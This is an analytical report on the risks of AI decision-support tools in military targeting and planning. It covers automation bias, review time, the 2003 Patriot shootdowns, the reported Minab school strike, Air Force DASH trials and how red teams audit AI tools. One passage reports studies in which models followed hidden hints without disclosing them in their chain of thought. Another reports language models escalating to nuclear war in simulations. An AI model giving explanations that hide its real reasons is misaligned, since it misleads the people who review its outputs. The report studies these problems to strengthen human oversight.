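| Time to review each one | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Share of wrong pairings that the officers catch | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong pairings that pass | 1.2 | 6 |
| Correct pairings that pass, if officers reject none of them | 54 | 108 |

The number of correct strikes doubles, but wrong ones rise fivefold, from about 14 to 72 over a twelve-hour shift. The model is no worse than before, and nobody attacked it. A developer who tested only the tool would report the same 10% error rate in both cases.

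The number of wrong pairings that pass rises fivefold because there are twice as many proposals and the officers miss 2.5 times the share of errors, half instead of a fifth. If the division also doubled the number of officers, the review time would stay at two minutes and 2.4 wrong pairings an hour would pass, twice the original number for twice the output. To keep the number at 1.2 with only two officers, the developer would have to cut the tool's error rate from 10% to 2%, or the officers would have to catch 90% of the errors in half the time.

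The real effect of time on the catch rate could be smaller or larger than this. The division could measure it by running the analytic red team's recommended timed trial at both speeds.

Automation bias and lack of time look similar from outside because both lead to quick approvals, but they need different remedies. Slowing the tool down helps an officer who wants to check its output but doesn't have time. It does little for an officer who has stopped checking, and regular tests with planted errors might work better in that case.

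### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A well-documented military case of these problems predates modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people on board. The Patriot's software followed rules that people had written and did not learn from data, but it did much the same job as the tool in the targeting cell, classifying objects for a crew.

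The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms, and much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

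In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole campaign found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that the batteries had too little information about what else was in the air. It also found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited defence against heavy missile attacks, but was poorly suited to a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

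Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. An affordable trial would probably not reveal an error that rare. The inquiries could still identify conditions that made the error more likely, such as the broad criteria and the training, and a sceptical reviewer could have questioned those before the war.

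### Several options with the same mistake

Staffs compare courses of action partly to protect themselves against a bad one. The comparison helps less if a single tool wrote all of them. Suppose a division must move tanks across a bridge that is too damaged to carry them, and each planner has a 20% chance of missing the damage. If three planners work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one tool writes three plans from one database, and the database has a 20% chance of being wrong about the bridge, there is a 20% chance that all three plans fail.

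Three planners on a real staff talk to each other and read the same intelligence, so they also share mistakes. Their true figure would be between 0.8% and 20%. But a tool can make shared mistakes harder to see, because it can produce options that differ in many details. Gallitelli, who examines an experimental planning system called COA-GPT, lists the ability to generate several courses of action quickly among the advantages of AI. A commander who reads ten plans may feel that the staff has considered everything, although all ten could depend on the same bridge.

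An example by Rosen and Anderson-Samways shows how this could happen in targeting, although they use it to explain how such systems work. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the system offers a different weapon with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The second set of options gives the people in charge a real choice about risk, but it doesn't prompt them to recheck whether the list identified the target correctly.

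### Unclear responsibility

Several people have a chance to stop a bad pairing before the guns fire. The developer tests the tool, an intelligence clerk maintains the records, the officer approves the pairing, and the commander approves the arrangement. Each may assume that one of the others did the checking.

An extra check can make things worse. One officer who catches 80% of errors misses 20%. Two officers who each catch 80% independently miss only 4%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, which is more than one careful officer would miss alone.

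Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that US policy does little to settle who is responsible. The main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support systems, on the presumption that a human who approves each strike is still exercising judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. CSET recommends that units have an officer for responsible AI, who would record mishaps and report them to a higher authority. Naming somebody is useful, but the targeting officer in the invented cell is already identifiable, and making him accountable for 30 pairings an hour would not give him any more time to check them.

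### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The count is not final. Several news reports say AI contributed to the strike, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about the strike itself.

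A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council published its findings in September 2026. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that it interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack, had failed to update their targeting databases, and had not confirmed that the building was a military objective. The school had been open since 2016 beside a Revolutionary Guard naval complex, and it had a playground and murals on its walls. The mission also concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so the missile did not stray from the complex next door.

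"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The mission called the strike a war crime, but Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The US government rejected the findings and has not formally accepted responsibility. Even so, the finding about the database fits what American officials have reportedly said in private.

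The claims about AI come mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's own investigation. The Pentagon has not released it, and in mid-October 2026 officials reportedly planned to hold it back until after the November elections. Other outlets have summarised Bloomberg's account:

- An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
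- US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven helped to reduce much of that work to minutes, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relates. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to limit civilian harm, and no member of one reviewed the site.
- Some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

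If the last of these claims is right, the staff and the company each thought checking the data was the other's job. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some. Software could apparently do at least part of the check the staff had expected, but nobody had built that feature before the strike.

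None of this shows that AI caused the strike. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. The database was wrong long before the war, and people working by hand from the same entry could have made the same mistake. There were also other possible causes. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School* reports that the UN mission criticised American leaders for publicly giving less priority to preventing civilian harm. Still, staff with hours to work on a list might have looked at a recent picture and seen a playground. Settling the question would require records of whether Maven ranked the site, what its screens showed about the age of the entry, and how long anyone spent reviewing it.

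The old record is therefore the best-supported of the failures reported at Minab. A shortage of time is plausible, given the number of targets, but the claims that people relied too much on AI and were confused about who should check the data still depend on anonymous officials.

### The list of failure modes

None of the eight failure modes needs an attacker, though an enemy can cause or worsen most of them:

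1. Stale or missing data: the records are old, or the sensors did not look in the right places. An enemy can add to this by altering records or hiding from the sensors.
2. Distribution shift: conditions differ from those in which the model learned. An enemy can bring this about by changing tactics or equipment, without touching the model.
3. A stand-in for the commander's aim: the tool maximises something that is easy to count but is not what the commander wants. An enemy who works out the measure can offer cheap targets that score well.
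4. Overconfident presentation: the screen makes an uncertain output look more certain than the evidence allows. Decoys that fool several sensors at once have the same effect.
5. Automation bias: people stop checking because the tool is usually right. An enemy doesn't have to cause this to profit from it, since a deception is more likely to work on people who no longer check.
6. Too little time to review: the tool produces proposals faster than people can examine them. An enemy can increase the load with false targets.
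7. Options that share one error: every alternative rests on the same wrong record or assumption. One altered record can therefore spoil all of them.
8. Unclear responsibility: each person assumes that someone else did the checking. This failure comes from the organisation itself, and an enemy has little direct influence on it.

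## What have experiments with AI-assisted staffs found?

The error rates and catch rates in the targeting cell are invented. Real ones would have to come from trials in which trained people work with AI tools. The US Air Force has held several since April 2025, most of them called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, software companies and a team of military programmers spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers try the tools in simulated fights and tell the programmers what to fix.

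### The three sprints of 2025

The first sprint, in April, was about deciding what to do with something on the battlefield, which could mean attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Henley (2025) describes the sprint in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. She works in Air Force public affairs, so her articles are the service's own account. American and Canadian battle managers went through one scenario with only their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. Their average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

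As with SABER's repeated experiments, some of the improvement could be due to practice, because the crews did the unaided run first. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, though. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

DASH 2, held in July, is the trial most like the targeting cell, because its tools chose the best available weapon for an identified target. An airman who took part says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that his team needed about ten minutes to do this without AI. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. It also reports that two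 companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the tools were about as accurate as humans.

One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm "would have raised" this to more than 90%. That wording suggests the higher figure was estimated afterwards. The estimate may well be right, but fixing the errors in one scenario can cause different errors in the next, so the company would need to test the corrected tool on new problems.

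Officials' figures for DASH 2 don't match. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team running the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force recalls that the algorithm took about eight seconds and the operators took 16 minutes, which would make the algorithm about 120 times faster. He also says the machine generated ten courses of action to the humans' three, which is about three times as many rather than 30 times as many. The two officers may have been describing different tools or counting different things. The software was much faster by either account, but the figures vary too much for a planner to rely on a particular multiple.

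General Claude added that the machine's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software had matched to a target without allowing for cloud. The War Zone's headline calls such errors hallucinations, a word that more often means invented facts. But this weapon exists and would suit the target on a clear day, so only an officer who considered the weather would reject the pairing. A battle manager also told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

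In DASH 3, in September, the tools had to produce whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance it would need. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans'. The humans typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

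Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, but this doesn't show that the tools could handle the problem with the clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by telling the crews that an airfield had closed. A tool could probably do well under this arrangement without working out that cloud blocks an infrared sensor. Some outputs also needed more work. One lieutenant described them as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

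### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger event called MASH, which linked the three functions from the previous year. One tool suggested what to do about a target, the next chose weapons, and the last built courses of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain who said his team used to take 50 minutes to an hour on a single task and could do five or six in that time with the software. That is about ten minutes per task. If the software again needed less than a minute, people still took up most of that time, though the captain didn't say how they spent it.

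His estimate is the most specific result the Air Force has released from MASH. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was continuing and mentioned only initial trends towards faster decisions and more viable options.

Error rates matter more once the tools form a chain. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chain is right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 97% each, it is right about 91% of the time. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time, again with independent mistakes, the plan would be sound about two times in three. The real figure could be higher if people or later tools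 catch earlier mistakes, or lower if a tool does worse than usual when its input is faulty.

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force member leading the crew. A photograph on Air Combat Command's page *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows researchers analysing data on the operators' workload. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a more demanding scenario, in which the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, but gives no figures for valid plans or errors. Ohlund said the trials were moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic but harder to score, because judges are less likely to agree on which plans are valid.

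### How much the 97% shows

The 97% to 48% comparison is the most impressive result of the series, so it deserves the most scrutiny. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither it nor Henley identifies the judges, gives the number of plans or the scoring rules, or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force also sponsored the tools. In future tests, it could hide each plan's origin from the judges, as Gallop and colleagues did in their premortem experiment, by first putting every plan into one format.

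The comparison is also between the best tool and what appears to be the human average. Seven teams built tools for DASH 3, and the best of seven will look good partly by luck. If all seven were equally good and produced valid plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93%. A boost of about 8 points from luck can't explain a gap of 49 points. But a headquarters choosing a tool would want to know how the other six did, and it would have been fairer to compare the best tool with the best human crew.

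Conditions in DASH 3 were also hard on the humans, as Ohlund told Breaking Defense. The Air Force deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure, with an hour to work. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the group also included senior people, but not how each level performed. Humans and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, and the humans often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use.

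So the trial compared overloaded people with a tool whose developers had prepared the data for it. War also overloads people and gives them problems they haven't trained for, but planners might have done a good deal better with the company's cleaned-up data and an ordinary search function. It would be worth testing this before concluding that the AI made the difference. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

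At least some of the scenarios included an enemy. An officer described DASH 2 to DefenseScoop as a generic "red versus blue" fight. But the published accounts don't mention anyone setting out decoys for the tools, altering their data or jamming their inputs. The results therefore show how the software performs when no one is corrupting its information, which an enemy of the targeting cell would try to do.

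The accounts also don't cover what would have happened if a crew had carried out the plans. A judge who calls a course of action valid means roughly that the aircraft can reach the target and the weapon suits it. The strike could still fail, or succeed without helping the commander. Running each plan through a computer model of the battle would only partly settle this. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. An opposing team free to react to the plans would probably be a better test.

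The validity figures cover the options the software proposed, not the ones the operators chose. In DASH 2, a tool that was right 70% of the time and offered 300 options per problem would have offered about 90 bad ones. The software ranked the options, so the operators did not have to read all 300, and the quality of the top few matters much more than the average. The most useful missing result is therefore how often a bad option came first and how often the operator accepted it. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force laboratory, collected data on the operators' performance and on how they worked with the tools, so it may already have the answer.

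### How people respond to a machine's advice

Two survey experiments did record whether people followed bad advice, though on a much simpler task. In the first, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They gave an answer, received advice they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

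Horowitz and Kahn found, as they expected, that people's reliance on AI did not simply rise or fall with how much they knew about it. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice even when they should have taken it (*algorithm aversion*). Those with a little more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to trust it too much. The finding for the most knowledgeable group is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

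Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. After five practice rounds, each participant identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

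The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did:

| Advice | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(Elsewhere in the paper the overall rates are 14% and 23%. The paper does not make clear why they differ, but the ratio between the groups is similar.)

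Neither group treated the AI's advice very differently from a human's. The cadets paid attention to how much testing the adviser had supposedly had, while the public did not. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in the advice was better calibrated than the public's, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason. They call their findings limited and do not claim to have proved this.

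Greater skill or effort at the task, rather than an understanding of AI, may explain at least part of why the cadets changed their answers less. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is barely better than chance when choosing between friend and enemy. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have more reason to take advice from anyone than people who can. Kahn and colleagues say that their tests control for individual differences, which may remove some of this effect. Comparing cadets and civilians with the same practice scores would be more convincing.

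In the experiment, the label had no bearing on whether the advice was correct, so a cadet who trusted the "extensively tested" adviser more gained nothing by it. In real life, trusting a well-tested system more makes sense because it is usually more reliable. But an officer in the targeting cell could still trust a system too much if the developer tested it extensively in a different climate.

To identify automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to give the right answer. They counted a case when a participant first disagreed with the AI and then switched to its wrong answer. This is a good definition because it leaves out people who agreed with the AI by coincidence and those who could not have known better. But it also leaves out anyone who would have made the same mistake without help, and it works only if the person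 answers before seeing the advice. In the targeting cell, the officer sees the tool's proposal first and may never form his own view.

Another important difference is that the experiment's advisers gave wrong advice in half of the conditions, whereas the cell's tool is wrong one time in ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Nobody has time to get used to a reliable tool in ten quick rounds of a 12-minute survey. The cadets might therefore resist bad advice less after a month with a system that was nearly always right.

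### Language models in wargames

Other researchers have studied what AI would choose if nobody reviewed its decisions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of simulated countries and found that the models tended to escalate conflicts in hard-to-predict ways. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in wargame simulations and found that the two behaved differently. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, so the results are mainly useful as history.

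*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a successor with newer models, put GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises and scored their moves on an escalation scale where strategic nuclear war was 1,000. Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2, whose median score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Claude's median was around 850 in both. Gemini's scores varied a lot, with the middle half spread over 338 points.

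GPT-5.2 would have seemed fairly restrained if tested only in open-ended games, so a headquarters that wants a language model's advice in a crisis should test it with and without a deadline. But a deadline in a game is different from an officer having two minutes to review a target, so we can learn little from the result about the pace of the targeting cell.

GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war in 14% of games, Gemini in 7% and Claude in none. These percentages would fit 14 games per model, which would mean two games for GPT-5.2 and one for Gemini. GPT-5.2 chose moves scored at 950 and 725, and a rule that simulates accidents raised both to 1,000, the score for strategic nuclear war. Only Gemini chose that outcome deliberately. Ranking the models by deliberate choices would put Gemini first instead of GPT-5.2, but one game is far too few to support a ranking. The finding that all three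 models were willing to make nuclear threats is more robust.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) continues this line of work, covering proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. But a game between models can't show whether a commander would accept or dismiss a model's reckless recommendation. Finding out would require giving real staffs the models' recommendations, including some bad ones, and recording what they did.

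### The missing catch rate

For the targeting cell, the most important measure is the share of plausible but wrong recommendations that trained staff catch when short of time. The DASH trials put trained staff under time pressure with tools that made mistakes, but the Air Force has not published how many of those mistakes the staff failed to catch. The West Point experiment recorded how people responded to wrong advice, but its participants were students who had only a few minutes' familiarity with the task and no experience with the adviser.

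The number matters more as staffs shrink. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If this is even roughly right, far fewer people are left who might happen to notice an error.

A first estimate would not be very expensive, because the organisers of a DASH could run the planted-error trial that the analytic red team proposed for the targeting cell. With 50 planted errors and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. At the cell's rate of six wrong proposals an hour, two officers would see 50 in a little over eight hours. That would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 50%, but only for those two officers. A useful study would need perhaps ten pairs of officers,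 working both early and late in their shifts, who had first spent some weeks with a tool that was usually right.

The study should also count the correct recommendations that officers reject, since an officer who rejects everything would catch every error. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example of too little trust. The American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

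## What does an analytic red team miss when AI shapes the decision?

The red team that the division borrowed for a week told the commander that nobody knew whether two minutes were enough to judge a pairing. It needed no knowledge of AI to find that. Faults inside the tool are harder for such a team, because its techniques work on claims that somebody has written down or can state when asked. If the team went through the eight failure modes in turn, it might end up with a list like this:

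| Failure mode | Question the team would ask | What it could not measure | What it might not think of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale or missing data | How old are the records? | The share of records that are wrong | The tool finds most targets in the north because most drones fly there |
| Distribution shift | Do conditions match the trials? | How far accuracy falls | The model recognises tanks partly by their dust |
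| Stand-in for the commander's aim | Which enemy action should the strikes prevent? | How often the tool ranks a lorry above a bridging vehicle | The developer retrained the tool on officers' past approvals |
| Overconfident presentation | Why should anyone believe 96%? | How many such "launchers" are real | Three reports came from one drone picture |
| Automation bias | Will the officers keep checking? | The catch rate after a month of good proposals | A more accurate tool could let more errors through |
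| Too little time | Can a tired officer do this in two minutes? | The catch rate at each speed | Probably little |
| Options that share one error | What do all the options depend on? | How often the shared record is wrong | Two separate tools read the same database |
| Unclear responsibility | Who checks the record? | Not much needs measuring | Probably little |

A competent team would probably name all eight in some form. It would need trials or the tool's logs to fill in the third column. The last column mostly reflects not knowing how models work, so an engineer on the team could supply some of it. Even with an engineer, the team would face four limits.

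### Explanations that may not be the real reason

When a red team asks a planner why he wants to cross a river at a particular bend, he gives reasons, and the team can test each one. A targeting tool may give only a confidence figure. A language model can supply reasons for the tool's output, but these may have little to do with how the tool produced it.

Researchers have tested this by adding a hint to the answer to a model's prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models frequently followed the hint but didn't mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Results vary between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models built to reason at length gave substantially more faithful accounts of their reasoning than ordinary models did, though the researchers tested only one kind of hint on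 one set of multiple-choice questions.

In the targeting cell, the hint might be an old label. Suppose a clerk once labelled a bus depot "suspected command post", and the tool now proposes the depot as a target, with a paragraph about aerials and vehicle tracks as justification. A red team that checks that justification will examine the aerials and tracks, but may never find the label that led the tool to choose the depot.

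People also give reasons that aren't the real ones. A planner may prefer a crossing because his colonel suggested it, and then cite doctrine. The techniques can still work when the team reviews a single plan, because the team can check whether a bridge will carry tanks without knowing why the planner chose it. They work less well with a tool that makes 1,440 proposals a day, because the team wants to predict what the tool will propose tomorrow, and for that it needs to know the real reason.

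The team can better test the AI's stated reason by changing the facts behind it. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers alter the factors presented as decisive in an explanation, then check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. For the depot, the team would remove the aerials from the sensor reports and see whether the AI still made the same proposal.

A staff at the US Army's Command and General Staff College did something similar in a wargame with a language model as umpire, according to Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026). The model ruled that a friendly battalion kept 75% of its combat power while pinning down a larger force. The staff thought this was too optimistic. The model's explanation cited strong air and artillery support. The figure fell to 65% with weaker artillery, 70% with weaker air support, and 55% with both.

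The figures moved in the direction that the explanation implied, and the exercise exposed the staff's unspoken assumption that the fire support would achieve little. But the article goes too far in treating the reruns as proof that the model's logic was sound. The reruns show that the model's output depended on fire support, not that a real battalion would keep 75% of its strength, and the article offers no real battle for comparison.

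Showing the officers more explanation is unlikely to solve the problem. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes or reoffending with an AI's help. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice.

### One assumption for the whole tool

The red team's board has a single line for the assumption that "the tool works about as well as it did in trials". The team rates it "caveated" and moves on to lines it understands better. But the line covers several claims, for instance that the tool recognises vehicles, spots duplicate reports, allows for the weather, picks a weapon within range and reads the right map. If each of those five claims has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. A participant who sees only the single line could easily estimate 90%.

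The team can fix this by splitting the line before anyone scores it. It then needs evidence for each part, and much of the existing evidence may come from the vendor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the DoD to go beyond "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations" and develop mission-specific tests and measures of how people and AI perform together.

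Academic work suggests some figures an analytic red team could ask for. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put language models through simulated conflicts and measured, among other things, how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets. The team could read such results and ask whether the simulation resembled the division's war, but it could hardly produce them itself in a week.

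Red teams often lack data. The one at Central Command could not measure whether Afghan forces would hold, but its warning was still worth having. An assumption about a tool is easier to test than one about an army, because the tool already exists and somebody can run it many times before the war starts. It matters little that the red team can't run the test itself if its report leads the commander to order one.

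### More options than anyone can read

The UK Ministry of Defence allows several hours for a deliberate red-teaming technique. The tools in the Air Force's second DASH trial offered about 300 options per problem. At three hours each, a red team would need about 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work, to examine every option.

Sampling helps find common faults but can miss rare ones, which can still kill people. If a fault affects one option in five, a random sample of 20 will include at least one example about 99% of the time. That falls to about 18% if the fault affects one option in a hundred.

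The team therefore has to examine the rule that produces the options. For the targeting cell, it could ask:

- What does the tool maximise?
- What can it never propose? It may have no way to suggest waiting, or sending another drone first.
- Which records can block a pairing, and what happens if one is blank?
- What does the tool do when two sensors disagree?

Knowing what the tool maximises helps the team assess every proposal. If the tool maximises confirmed hits, for example, the team knows without reading any pairings that it will tend to favour lorries.

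Armies already work this way with people, as when a red team reviews rules of engagement rather than every shot. An AI tool is harder to review because only part of it consists of rules that somebody can read, such as filters and weights. The developer may be unable to write down what the model treats as a tank. Gallitelli lists this opacity among the risks of AI in planning, along with overfitting, where a model has learned quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new cases. For the learned part, the team can only compare inputs with outputs, and it will probably need technical help to do that well.

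Faster planning also leaves a red team less time to review the plan, which it used to read while the planners worked. An article in War on the Rocks points out that slow, laborious methods once forced planners to dwell on complex issues, and that the speed of AI could leave too little time for judgement.

### Reviews that go out of date

Suppose the red team visits in March and the developer retrains the tool every week. By September the cell is using the 26th new version. If each retraining has a 5% chance of undoing something the team relied on, there is about a 26% chance that everything the team relied on still holds.

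The audit that Gerber wants at every plan review would help, but the model may be retrained before the next review. The team could add a list of events that should prompt a fresh look at particular assumptions: a new version of the model, a new data source, a change in the hourly rate, or a move to different terrain.

Retraining the model would make the team's findings about accuracy out of date, but much of the report would still hold. Retraining would not extend the two minutes or settle what the commander wants the strikes to achieve.

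### What the team is well placed to find

Gerber thinks AI makes assumption audits more necessary. She says red teams look for biases, blind spots and unevaluated assumptions as sources of failure, and that AI can worsen all three. It can encode biases from its training data, create blind spots when nobody can see how an algorithm works, and produce confident outputs that rest on unvalidated assumptions.

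This is a good argument that somebody should check, but it doesn't show that a traditional red team can. Gerber gives no example of an audit that caught an AI fault. An analytic red team also has the least access to biased training data and opaque algorithms, and is much better able to examine the assumptions.

A stronger reply to the four limits is that some of the worst faults in the targeting cell lie outside the model. The team has already caught the unrealistic review time. It can find a wrong aim in the tool by asking the commander what he wants and the developer what the tool maximises. It can also spot misuse, such as treating a ranked list of suggestions as a list of confirmed targets. The reported confusion at Minab over who should check for old intelligence is a similar case, because a red team would ordinarily ask who checks the age of a record, and nobody needs access to the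 software to answer.

Red-team training also covers how people behave around a tool. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that people give extra weight to anyone with formal or informal authority, and Oren lists anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to a first idea, among the biases that hold staffs back. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which both appeared. The organisers had discouraged one team from using AI at first, but as soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan.

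The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players realised this about thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." A trained observer would have recognised the problem without knowing anything about GPT-4o.

### Language models as red teams

Having AI criticise the plans as well is attractive because trained people are scarce and AI planning is fast. Defense One (2025) published a proposal for small staffs whose AI agents would play the opposition and vary key assumptions. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, is building a similar system called Thunderforge. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that Thunderforge's agents would critique war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners had neglected. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of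 Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise.

Some projects with similar descriptions are really red cells. For example, George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) tested whether an AI adversary could pursue coherent objectives over several turns of a NATO Arctic wargame.

The staff-college wargame came closer to analytic red teaming, because the model's ruling led the staff to a hidden assumption. But when the staff gave the model detailed prompts listing every friendly action, the results consistently favoured friendly forces, and people had to correct them. The staff judged the results from a shorter prompt more realistic. These findings count against the article's conclusion that AI can be "a powerful red team" because it has no friendly bias. They also suggest that a headquarters could get a reassuring review just by describing its plan in detail.

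Two of the same people later tested AI on mission analysis, the step where a staff works out its tasks, facts and assumptions. According to Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), a staff of 14 students took about five hours (roughly 70 person-hours), while two students with AI agents took two hours (roughly four person-hours). The AI briefing scored 60% for equivalence to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied heavily on graphics. It left out some elements, such as risk assessments, because the agents' instructions had gaps.

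The article also claims that AI surfaced hidden assumptions, but it gives no example, and the score could not have shown this. A perfect score meant an exact match with the human product, so any assumption that AI found and the 14 students missed would have counted as a difference.

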